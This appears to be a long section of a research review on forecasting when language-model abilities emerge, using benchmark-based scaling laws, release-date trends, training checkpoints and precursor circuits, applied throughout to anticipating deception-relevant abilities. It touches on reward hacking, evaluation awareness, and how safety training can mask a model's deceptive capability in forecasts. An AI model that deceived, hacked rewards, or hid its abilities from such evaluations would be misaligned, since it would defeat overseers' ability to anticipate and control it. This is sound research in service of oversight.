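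It would be safer to fine-tune on questions about beliefs, with equal numbers of true- and false-belief stories, and to keep the deception tasks for testing. This also avoids training a model to lie. Researchers could backtest the forecast now on a model family whose larger models already answer such questions well, by fitting the law only to the models that score near chance and comparing the predicted onset with the real one. Including a few skills that the larger models still lack would show how often the method gives a false alarm.

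## Predicting from benchmark scores across many models

Forecasters can also use benchmark scores from many unrelated models, whereas hints and fine-tuning get more information out of a few related ones. Using these scores requires no training, because developers have released hundreds of open models and many have already been tested on the same standard benchmarks.

The same amount of training compute can yield different levels of capability in different model families (sets of models that one developer trains at several sizes). BLOOM's largest version took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train and scores 31% on MMLU, while Llama 2 7B took less than a quarter of that compute and scores 44%. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore replaces compute with a few measures of capability calculated from benchmark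 scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that these scaling laws are called "observational" because the measures come from observed scores.

### From benchmark scores to a curve

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect each model's scores on a set of standard benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues used eight, on subjects such as general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Their 77 models came from 21 families, and all were base models, which have had no post-training.
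2. Reduce the scores to a few numbers per model with principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy on the target task from these components.
4. Convert the result into the training compute that a reference family would need to do equally well.

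The second step assumes that a model's score on benchmark i is

B_i ≈ γ_i·S

where S is the model's list of capabilities and γ_i is a list of weights for that benchmark. The dot means multiplying each capability by its weight and adding the results. Three components accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The first is roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second gives more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly to programming.

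The third step is a regression on the target task:

ln(Y/(1 − Y)) ≈ β·S + α

Y is accuracy on the task, β gives the importance of each capability, and α sets the starting level. β and α are the same for every model family, so two models with the same capabilities should do equally well whoever trained them. The full formula also allows accuracy to level off above zero, at a floor of up to 20%.

Families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability:

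S ≈ θ_f·log C + ν_f

C is training compute, and θ_f and ν_f are constants for family f. For the first component, the straight line fitted well in every family with a consistent training recipe (R² was above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). Substituting this line into the regression gives, for one family,

ln(Y/(1 − Y)) ≈ w·log C + b

where w and b combine the earlier constants. Llama 2 is the reference family. Solving its equation for compute gives every other model a Llama 2 equivalent, C̄:

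log C̄ = (β·S + α − b)/w

For example, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, a small model trained mostly on computer code, took 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Putting its benchmark scores into the published formula for three-digit subtraction gives about 7.9 × 10^22 FLOP of equivalent Llama 2 compute, so it should do as well on this task as a Llama 2 model trained with about five times its compute.

These weights are useful for prediction, but they don't explain much. In the subtraction formula, the benchmark with the largest weight is a set of pronoun puzzles in several languages, and better scores on two common-sense benchmarks lower the forecast. Benchmark scores rise and fall together, so a regression can assign them odd weights.

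### Tests on stronger models

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) and tested the curves on the other 30. They chose four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. On all four, forecasts based on capabilities were much more accurate than forecasts based on training compute.

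The published formulas show how far each forecast had to extrapolate. The table gives compute in Llama 2 equivalents, except for the limit in the second column, which is the actual training compute of the models used in the fit.

| Task | Compute limit for the fit (FLOP) | Predicted score of a Llama 2 model at that limit | Compute for a predicted score of 50% (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 8.4 × 10^22 | 9% | 1.1 × 10^24 |
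| Persian questions | 8.4 × 10^22 | 2% | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 2.1 × 10^22 | 16% | 4.2 × 10^22 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.1 × 10^22 | 18% | 1.0 × 10^23 |

The forecasts for the two language tasks are more impressive than the one for subtraction, because their 50% points are about 14 and 51 times the limit, compared with only 2 times for subtraction.

For another task, transcribing words into phonetic script, the researchers correctly forecast a rise in performance but not its shape. They suggest that their benchmarks may not cover the skills the task requires. The benchmarks could also miss skills required for tests of deception, since none of the eight is about what other people believe.

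The method can also include models whose developers keep their size and compute secret. Ruan and colleagues used this to forecast results on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two sets of tasks that require a model to act over many steps. They held out the top 10% of models (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard) and accurately forecast their scores from models that scored at least 10 percentage points lower. When they held out 20% of the models on AgentBench, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

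That is good evidence that ability as an agent follows general capability, but it comes from very few test models, and both predicted scores were averages over many tasks. Averages are easier to forecast than individual tasks, and a test of a single deception-relevant ability is more like an individual task. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier findings that total benchmark performance is predictable from compute, while individual tasks can be noisy and not all of them scale predictably.

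The most convincing test used models that didn't exist when the curves were fitted. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts for the four emergent tasks held up. Those for school mathematics problems without step-by-step reasoning were slightly off, though still better than forecasts based on compute.

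However, each of these forecasts used the new model's own benchmark scores. They show that the relationship between benchmark scores and task performance held for new models, but not that those scores can be predicted before training. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer first has to estimate its capabilities by testing smaller models in the same family and extrapolating the trend with compute.

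### Models already past the threshold

Wu and Lo object that observational laws and similar methods usually include models past the emergence threshold in the fit, and so don't predict emergence. Similarly, Snell and colleagues write that forecasts for later models can be highly accurate once some models have begun to improve on a task, but that they knew of no method that works when every existing model is still at chance.

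Ruan and colleagues describe the models in their fits as "only slightly above random". That description is fair for the two language tasks, where the curve gives a Llama 2 model at the compute limit 9% on one and 2% on the other. For Persian questions, few models were above chance, and the forecast had a wide confidence interval.

The description fits the arithmetic tasks less well. With the usual compute limit, so many models in the fit were close to perfect that the forecast was trivial. The researchers cut the limit to a quarter and removed GSM8K from the benchmarks because it overlaps with arithmetic. But a compute limit doesn't exclude models that use compute efficiently. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B is below the reduced limit, and the formula gives it about 82% on three-digit subtraction. The subtraction curve therefore relied partly on models whose accuracy had already jumped.

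In further checks, they lowered the limit to 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP on one task and 8 × 10^21 on another and still got reasonable forecasts. They raised the limit for newer and harder benchmarks. They chose only benchmarks on which some existing models did better than trivially, and said they needed the higher limit to include enough of those models in the fit.

When every model scores near zero, the data barely constrain the fitted curve. Suppose one model answers 1 of 1,000 questions correctly and another, with ten times the equivalent compute, answers 3. Extending the line through their log-odds predicts 50% accuracy at about 190,000 times the second model's compute. If the second model had answered 5 questions correctly, the prediction would be about 1,900 times its compute, and with 2 it would be about 900 million times. Chance alone could easily produce these differences in score. Van Adrichem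 and colleagues found with Qwen2.5 that predictions from a fit to near-zero scores can be wrong by almost the full range of the scale.

Adding more models that score at the floor doesn't solve this. It also doesn't show which capabilities the task depends on, because scores that hardly vary can't be matched to differences in mathematics or programming ability.

The capability measures still work for weak models. The first component rises smoothly over at least five orders of magnitude of compute, even though small models score at chance on some of the benchmarks in it. The missing information is about the target task, so a forecaster could keep the components and replace accuracy on that task with a finer measure, such as the log-odds of the right word or a pass rate from repeated sampling. This combination would use each method where the other is weak, but Ruan and colleagues didn't test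 it.

The criticism is therefore right that observational laws can't give the first warning that an ability is coming. But if several models already score 5% or 10% on a test of deception, the laws are suited to predicting how soon another will score 75%, which a developer still wants to know.

### Forecasting from a release date

Outside forecasters often don't know how much compute the next model will use. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this problem by forecasting from the model's release date. They predict the best performance available at a given time, since the strongest models are the most likely to bring new risks.

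They compare six methods. Each starts from either the release date or training compute, adjusted for models trained on unusually large amounts of text. From there, the forecaster can predict a benchmark score directly or go through a measure of general capability. One such measure is the first principal component. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The two-step version is

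z = cx + d, then y = σ(ez + f)

where x is the date or the logarithm of compute, z is general capability, y is the benchmark score and σ is the S-shaped curve. The researchers fit the straight line only to models that were the best for their date or compute. They fit the curve to all models, on the assumption that capability and benchmark scores have the same relationship in leading models as in the rest.

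The backtest used 38 models, sorted by release date into four groups. Each method was fitted to the first group and used to forecast the second, then fitted to the first two and used to forecast the third, and so on. The table gives the root mean square error (a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses) for the leading models on six benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
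|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The date probably works well because it reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. But these errors come from short forecasts. Some test periods lasted only two months, and the researchers acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer ones.

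For the real forecasts, they used the second-best method, which predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date and then its benchmark score from that rating. They chose it because nearly every leading public model has an Elo rating. They forecast scores on three benchmarks for AI agents: SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported software bugs), Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) and RE-Bench (machine learning research engineering). On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts.

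They made two forecasts where they could. The lower one used their simple agent program, which had a few basic tools and a limit of 50 messages. The higher one added the best publicly reported results. The choice matters a lot, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their program and 62% with the best public one.

### How the forecasts for January 2026 turned out

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 for two of the three benchmarks and compares them with survey forecasts made about a year earlier.

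| Benchmark | Forecast, simple program | Forecast, best public program | Survey's median forecast | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the higher forecast was 6 points too high, an error smaller than the average in the backtest. But the best score rose from about 62% to 81% over the year, and the method had predicted 87%, so it overestimated the gain by about a third. The people in the survey made nearly the same mistake, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* calls progress on this benchmark "surprisingly slow". The lower forecast was for one fixed program, so the best score doesn't test it.

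The RE-Bench forecast was much too low, and the survey's human forecasters did far better. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents passed that level by the end of 2025, near the early end of the interval. The forecast relied on eight models whose evaluators had put little effort into getting the best results from them. The highest score among these models was 0.51, while the survey gave its forecasters a starting point of 0.60, so some of the forecast's error was already present in its starting data.

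For Cybench, the forecasts were 55% and 66%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that scores rose faster than the survey's combined forecast predicted, so 66% is more likely to be too low than too high.

The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too low because almost all their data came from before reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The warning was sound, since a straight line fitted to the older models would have missed the faster progress that followed. Epoch AI found that the leading score on its index of general capability has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

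But faster general progress can't explain why the SWE-bench forecast was too high. The conversion from general capability to scores on that benchmark must also have been wrong, possibly because the higher forecast mixed results from the simple program with results from specialised ones. If newer models had more of the specialised results, the fitted curve would have been too steep.

Whether a forecast is judged accurate also depends on which results count. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that the survey excluded an early score of 71.7% for OpenAI's o3 because the model was allowed five attempts per problem. A forecast for deception would need a similar rule about how many attempts are allowed.

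### Applying the method to a test of deception

The simplest target is again a false-belief test with a one-word answer. The evaluator would run it on a range of base models, look up or measure their standard benchmark scores, and fit the curve. Researchers have already fitted curves across model families for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

About a dozen well-chosen models may be enough to fit the curve. Ruan and colleagues looked for the subset of models that, when used alone to fit the curve, would give the smallest expected error on the rest. This requires only the benchmark scores, so an evaluator can choose the models before running the new test. For school mathematics problems, the curves fitted to 12 of the 47 models were close to those fitted to all 47. Randomly chosen models gave much worse results, even in larger numbers.

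Their 12 models made up four complete families: Llama 2, Llama 3, DeepSeek-Coder and Falcon. Newer families should now replace some of these, but the mix is still sensible. It includes weak and strong general models and some trained for programming, which helps to separate one capability from another.

For deception, the number of models that score above chance matters more than the total number of models. The curve has at least four constants to fit, one for each component and one for the starting level, so three or four models above chance would be too few. The test also needs many questions. With 96 two-option questions, the standard error for a model that guesses is about 5 percentage points, so a score of 55% is barely distinguishable from chance.

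Because guessing gives 50%, the evaluator should rescale the scores so that chance is zero and a perfect score is still 100%. Trott and colleagues found an average score of 56.4% among 41 open models, which becomes about 13%, and a best score of 74.5%, which becomes 49%. The method works for scores in this range. A researcher could hold out the stronger models' scores and check whether the weaker models' scores predict them.

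True- and false-belief stories need separate curves, as they do with log-probability. Each curve also assumes that accuracy only rises or only falls as the relevant capabilities grow, so it would fail on a task like Hagendorff's second-order deception, where scores fell far below chance before they rose.

Adding a benchmark or two on related skills, such as keeping track of objects in a story, would help. These benchmarks shouldn't include false-belief questions, for the same reason that Ruan and colleagues removed GSM8K when forecasting arithmetic. The false-belief stories should also be new, because the method assumes that no model family has seen the test questions in training, and the classic stories are widely published.

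Post-trained models are harder to use because post-training can change different skills by different amounts. It raised Llama 2's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, by 7 to 8 percentage points in both the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models. On MMLU, the smaller model gained 3 points and the larger one lost 6. The pattern in general capabilities still holds after post-training. Among the instruction-tuned models in the 2024 study, three components accounted for 98.6% of the variation, slightly more than among base models.

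Safety training creates a larger problem if the test asks a model to deceive someone. It may cause two models with identical benchmark scores to differ greatly in how often they attempt deception, so a curve that depends only on those scores cannot fit both.

Developers may well train their newest and strongest models most heavily against deception. Differences of this kind would then vary with capability and bias the forecast, rather than just add noise. For example, four successive models might succeed in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the deceptions they attempt, but attempt deception in 90%, 70%, 40% and 10% of trials. Their scores would be 18%, 28%, 24% and 8%. A forecaster would conclude from these scores that the ability had peaked and then faded, when it had in fact quadrupled. Testing more models with the same pattern would make the wrong forecast look more certain.

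*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a scaling law that allows for systematic differences between model families. Such a law could account for a difference shared by every model in a family, but it wouldn't help if a developer changed its safety training from one model to the next.

Using base or helpful-only models with a fixed instruction to deceive reduces the problem here too, but outside evaluators can usually test closed models only after post-training, so they would have to leave most of them out. Including such models was one of the method's main advantages. A developer can still test its own models before safety training and place them on the curve.

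The method that starts from a release date has the same problem because it relies on the leading public models. Its forecasts also depend on how hard evaluators try to get the best performance. For SWE-bench Verified, where many teams had competed to raise scores, the forecast date for agents reaching 90% was March 2026 with the best public programs and January 2028 with the simple one. If few people have tried to build the best possible agent for a deception test, its results will resemble the low-effort RE-Bench data, and a date extrapolated from them is likely to be too late.

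## Reading earlier checkpoints of a training run

Training one large model also produces a series of weaker ones, because developers save checkpoints along the way. Forecasters can use checkpoints of a small model to stand in for larger models with less training, as Snell and colleagues did. Checkpoints of the large model itself may show, before the run ends, that an ability is developing.

### Equal loss, equal ability

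Checkpoints can stand in for other models only if two models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities, even when one is small and trained for a long time and the other is large and trained briefly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* tested this with models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The researchers evaluated a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. On each of twelve benchmarks, the scores of all three sizes fell on a single curve when plotted against pretraining loss.

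On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese), they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score on the multiple-choice tests did improve before that point, but it got no better than 0.75, which a model earns by giving all four options equal probability. The researchers describe such an ability with a threshold, η:

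score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here L is the pretraining loss, and f rises as L falls. Setting the loss in the scaling law equal to η gives the model size at which scores leave the floor:

N = (c/(η − L0))^(1/a)

The forecast size is sensitive to small errors when the threshold, η, is close to the irreducible loss, L0. With an exponent *a* of 0.35, lowering η by 0.05 makes the forecast size 35% larger if η starts 0.5 above L0, but 3.2 times as large if η starts only 0.15 above L0.

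Locating the threshold with a small model also requires that model to get below it. The same researchers trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and these stayed close to chance on the four tests.

Training a small model for longer lowers its loss only up to a point. Suppose a 1-billion-parameter model's loss stays at least 0.30 above L0 because of its size, however much text it is trained on. For a 10-billion-parameter model, the part of the loss due to size is about 0.13. If limited training text adds another 0.10 by the end of the larger model's run, its final loss is 0.23 above L0. With a data exponent of 0.37, its loss falls to 0.30 above L0 about a quarter of the way through training. For the remaining three quarters, its loss is lower than any checkpoint of the small model can reach, so the small model can't be used to find which abilities appear there.

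### The training data have to stay the same

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints to find out what changes the relationship between loss on general text and loss on benchmark answers. They fitted the curve

L_test = K(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

where L_text is the loss on general text and L_test is the loss on a benchmark's right answers. The two E terms are the lowest losses the model could reach on each, and K and κ are fitted constants.

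Changing the training text moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from one collection moved it slightly. Changing the model size, passage length or optimiser settings had little or no effect, and the same was true of replacing Llama's architecture with Mamba's, which has no attention mechanism. The curve also fitted a Mamba model that never beat chance on ARC Challenge, so it can describe progress while accuracy is still no better than chance. But it predicts the loss on the right answer, and accuracy also depends on how probable the model finds the wrong options.

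Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this relationship the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss). They make the stronger assumption that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same perplexity. The assumption is attractive because direct forecasts of individual tasks often fail, and they cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. But the evidence from Mayilvahanan and colleagues concerns losses, so it doesn't establish that success rates also match.

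A developer that changes its training data has to repeat the small runs, as with the emergence laws. Loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so an evaluator comparing models can instead measure each model's total loss on the same held-out text and divide it by the number of bytes.

### Abilities that arrive at random steps

Even with the same data, an ability can appear at different times in different runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia models at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each size. Each run used a different random seed, which set the starting weights. The study counted an ability as present once the right token was the model's most probable next token.

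One task was to repeat a string that had already appeared in the prompt. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned it, but some runs of smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, although the timing varied between runs of the same size. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Since probability is continuous, all-or-nothing grading can't explain the jump.

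The jumps coincided with changes in attention. A language model contains many attention heads, each of which controls how much information a token receives from each earlier token. To test whether new attention patterns caused the jump, the researchers compared the checkpoints just before and just after it:

1. They ran the same prompt through both checkpoints.
2. In the earlier one, they replaced one head's attention pattern with the pattern from the later one and recorded how much the probability of the right token changed.
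3. After doing this for every head, they selected the 16 with the largest effect and replaced their patterns together.

This recovered most of the ability. Repeating a string depended on at least two kinds of attention head, one attending to the previous token and one attending to the token to be copied.

The earlier checkpoint could therefore already use the information once the right attention patterns supplied it. This is good evidence about what caused the jump, but it can't serve as a warning, because the evaluator needs the later checkpoint to get the patterns. Neighbouring checkpoints are also only 1,000 steps apart for most of the run, which is 0.7% of the 143,000 training steps.

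In experiments with artificial tasks, Baherwani and colleagues found that attention patterns become harder to learn as the input gets longer. On one task, a model made no progress in 10,000 training steps on the longest inputs, but learned almost immediately when the researchers biased its attention towards the right pattern. If this also holds for deception, a model could learn to tell a lie in a short exchange before it learns to tell the same lie when it depends on one remark made much earlier in a long conversation. This is speculative because the study's language models had under 1 billion parameters and its tasks were elementary.

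### Why one run per size can mislead

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports that training runs cluster into successes and failures, which can also make a scaling curve look discontinuous. The researchers trained 200 to 250 small models of each size on addition and counting. With the same data and training settings, counting scores jumped between neighbouring sizes for one seed and rose in nearly a straight line for another.

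A larger model is more likely to be in the successful cluster, but any single run can be in either. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 5%.

| Relative model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average score over many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% |
| 4 | 60% | 56.0% |
| 8 | 90% | 81.5% |

The average score rises steadily with model size, but a developer with one run per size sees only scores of 5% or 90%. The most likely sequence is 5%, 5%, 90%, 90%, which has a probability of 34% and makes the ability seem to appear suddenly at the third size. In about a quarter of sequences, a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded.

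The researchers found a similar split in language models. Training many of them from scratch would have cost too much, so they reset the final attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models with 80 different seeds, then trained the models on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When these questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter models formed two groups. One scored near 0% because it didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter models consistently scored about 25% or higher. Much of the split therefore reflects whether the models used the required format, so it isn't strong evidence of random differences in knowledge.

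These results weaken the claim that equal loss means equal ability. Across the 80 seeds, the general training loss varied smoothly around a single peak, while the loss on MMLU answers fell into two groups. A forecaster who knew only the training loss couldn't have told which models would answer properly.

Some abilities vary more than others in when they appear across seeds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that abilities generally appear at similar stages of training, although some runs differ substantially. A forecaster therefore has to measure the variation for the ability in question.

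### Signs of progress before the loss falls

A model can change internally while its score or loss stays flat. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks with known solutions, such as binary addition and finding the shortest path through a graph. On six of them, the loss changed little over a wide range of compute and then fell quickly.

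The researchers used linear probes to look for intermediate results of the standard solution. These probes are simple formulas trained to read a quantity from a model's internal activity. In binary addition, for example, the solver has to carry a 1 when a column adds up to 2 or more. Probes could read the carry for the first columns before the loss fell. The researchers call information that models learn during the flat phase "quiet features".

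Removing the carry from a model that had mastered 16-bit addition raised its loss from less than one billionth to 0.03, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. This shows that the finished model uses the carry, but not that learning the carry early caused the later drop in loss. Removing another feature, the next digit of the first number, had no effect on 16-bit addition but a large effect on 32-bit addition. Many quiet features also faded after the loss fell, so a weakening probe signal doesn't necessarily mean that the model is losing the ability.

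*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes similar cases in language models. Attention to grammatical structure appeared before scores on a grammar test improved, and circuits for recalling facts formed while factual knowledge was still on a plateau. But nearly all such evidence is retrospective, because researchers usually study the finished mechanism and then look for signs of it in saved checkpoints. A probe trained on one checkpoint also works less well on others, because models change how they represent information during training.

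### Forecasting induction from a precursor

Induction is one of the few abilities for which researchers have made forecasts. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, a model capable of induction predicts "B". The attention heads that do this are called induction heads.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings predict when these heads form:

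training tokens at onset = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the number of passages the model processes before each weight update, and C is the length of a passage in tokens. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives an onset of about 46 million tokens for 16 passages per update and about 170 million for 128. Predicted and observed onsets had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size had no significant effect. For this mechanism, researchers can therefore train a very small model with the same settings to find out when a large one will acquire it.

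The formula predicts the same onset for every run with the same settings. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict how onset differs between such runs. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed, and induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning sign was a precursor that induction heads build on, the previous-token head, which is an attention head that attends to the token immediately before the current one. The warning was triggered when the head's score on a test of this behaviour reached 0.10.

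Howe also trained models that could not learn induction, either because their text contained no repeated sequences or because they had only one layer. Any alarm on these runs was therefore false. In a second language, designed to provoke false alarms, the previous token helps predict the next one even without repetition, so the precursor can form for reasons other than induction.

| Language and alarm | Rank correlation with onset | Median lead | False alarms |
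|---|---|---|---|
| First language, precursor | 0.977 | 975 steps | 0 of 15 |
| First language, training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps | Not reported |
| Trap language, precursor alone | Not reported | Not reported | 10 of 10 |
| Trap language, precursor and early copying | 1.000 | 1,900 steps | 0 of 10 |

A rank correlation near 1 means the alarms came in almost the same order as the onsets. The loss alarm did as well as the precursor on this measure, but it went off only when induction was already appearing. In the trap language, the precursor gave a false alarm on every run that could not learn induction. Requiring slight signs of copying at the same time removed these false alarms, though zero false alarms in ten runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 26%.

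Howe also tested the forecasts on new runs, fixing the rule in advance, including a 300-step interval for the onset. Onset fell within the interval in all ten runs of a wider model trained on less repetitive text, and in nine of ten runs on a different language. However, halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, made the gap between alarm and onset 2.27 times as long. The alarm usually came about 84% of the way to onset, so Howe replaced the fixed lead with a multiplier. Under the new rule, the predicted onset is about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times.

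The new interval contained the onset in all five runs of a further test, but it is much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, it spans 1,375 steps, from step 6,105 to step 7,480, while the onsets in the original 30 runs were spread over only 1,750 steps. The narrower interval is far more useful when the training settings are familiar.

Public checkpoints provide some evidence that the precursor also forms before the copying ability in larger models. Howe found this order in Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2. The checkpoints also give reason for caution about forecasting from training settings alone. Aoyama and colleagues thought that induction heads had probably formed before OLMo's earliest public checkpoint, at about 4 billion tokens, but Howe found that copying was still below the threshold at 8 billion. Aoyama and colleagues measured an attention pattern and Howe measured a behaviour, so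 the heads may have formed well before the model could use them reliably.

Alarms can also stop working when the training method changes. Howe tested this on networks that fit their training data long before they can handle new examples. A forecaster that combined several signals to limit false alarms gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on ordinary runs, but lost that warning when Howe changed the training method. A simpler probe kept much of its warning time after the change but was more prone to false alarms.

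### Looking for a precursor of deception

Researchers have not established a precursor circuit for any deception-relevant ability. Sahin and colleagues found components that track outdated representations, and these could be a starting point in the search for a precursor to false-belief reasoning. But they aren't specific to reasoning about minds, so they could fail as a warning sign in the same way the previous-token head did in the trap language.

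A behavioural sign could make the alarm more specific. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, accuracy on plain facts mostly rose before accuracy on false beliefs, so an evaluator could require both rising accuracy on facts and development of the candidate circuit before raising the alarm. Researchers could already look for such a circuit in that model's saved checkpoints, then check whether it also appears in Pythia models, which stayed at chance on the same stories. If it does, the circuit may be a false alarm, or Pythia may have been on course to learn the task with more training. A clearer test would be to train models on text without stories about mistaken beliefs, although removing all of them would be difficult.

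Variation between seeds would remain a problem even with a good precursor. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* notes that studies rarely repeat a training run with several seeds, and that doing so with large models is too expensive. A developer can repeat its small runs and use the share in which the ability appears to estimate its probability, but the estimate will be uncertain. If the ability appears in three of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for that probability is about 7% to 65%. The developer also has to estimate how the probability changes with model size.

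Finally, pretraining checkpoints have not had the post-training that may bring out an ability. A checkpoint may fail a test because it can't follow the instructions, and *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* notes that instruction tuning can raise scores on tasks such as MMLU and GSM8K. Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving every checkpoint the same short post-training before testing it, or by fine-tuning checkpoints on the task, as Snell and colleagues did. Neither method would reproduce months of reinforcement learning, which may teach skills that short training doesn't.

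Evaluators should therefore test checkpoints from post-training too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a model that predicts reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward. The model uses measurements such as the diversity of the system's outputs and how far its behaviour has drifted during training. Given one case that leads to reward hacking and one that doesn't, it rates the first as riskier 82% of the time. It predicts what a system is inclined to do, so evaluators would still have to test deception-relevant abilities separately.

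## How forecasts of other emergent tasks have turned out

Most tests of forecasting methods are backtests, in which researchers predict the scores of models that already exist. In an early exception, OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's results before the model had finished training.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. One was for the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI predicted this loss accurately by fitting a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

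The other forecast was for pass rates on HumanEval, the programming test that Hu and colleagues later used for PassUntil. The models in the fit had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI registered the forecast before training ended, using only information available before it began. The formula was

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. It resembles the PassUntil law, with compute in place of model size. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, on which the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. OpenAI gave no error figures.

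Extrapolating by a factor of 1,000 can be fairly accurate if the slope k is well measured. Suppose the forecast value of −(average of log pass rate) is 1, but the true k is 0.02 lower than the fitted one. The actual value is then 1.15, so the typical pass rate is 32% instead of the forecast 37%.

OpenAI made the slope easier to measure by using only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once, given many attempts, so even the small models scored above zero on each one. The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems, which were probably the most like an emergent task.

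The formula also predicts the average logarithm of the pass rate, which differs from the share of attempts that succeed. Two problems with pass rates of 1% and 81% have the same average log pass rate as two problems at 9% each, but their ordinary average is 41% rather than 9%.

OpenAI cautioned that some abilities remain hard to predict. Its example was hindsight neglect, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, which collected tasks on which larger models do worse. The model reads about a bet and must decide whether it was worth taking. For example, a woman accepts a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and happens to win. On average the bet loses $89.50, so the right answer is no, but a model that judges by the outcome would answer yes. The worked examples in the prompt have correct answers but are misleading, because judging by the outcome gives those same answers.

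According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), scores on this task generally start near chance and fall below it at around 10^22 FLOP. GPT-4 reversed the decline, so anyone who had extended the downward trend would have forecast too low a score. Hagendorff's second-order deception scores also fell and then rose, so a forecaster of deception should take this example at least as seriously as the successful HumanEval forecast.

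### How many tasks follow a simple trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how common such irregular trends are. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had trained models on several collections of text. On 18 of the tasks (39%), scores improved smoothly and closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. The researchers sorted the other 28 into five patterns:

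- **Inverse:** scores get worse as models improve at predicting text.
- **Nonmonotonic:** scores change direction at least once.
- **Noisy:** scores improve, but with a lot of scatter around the trend.
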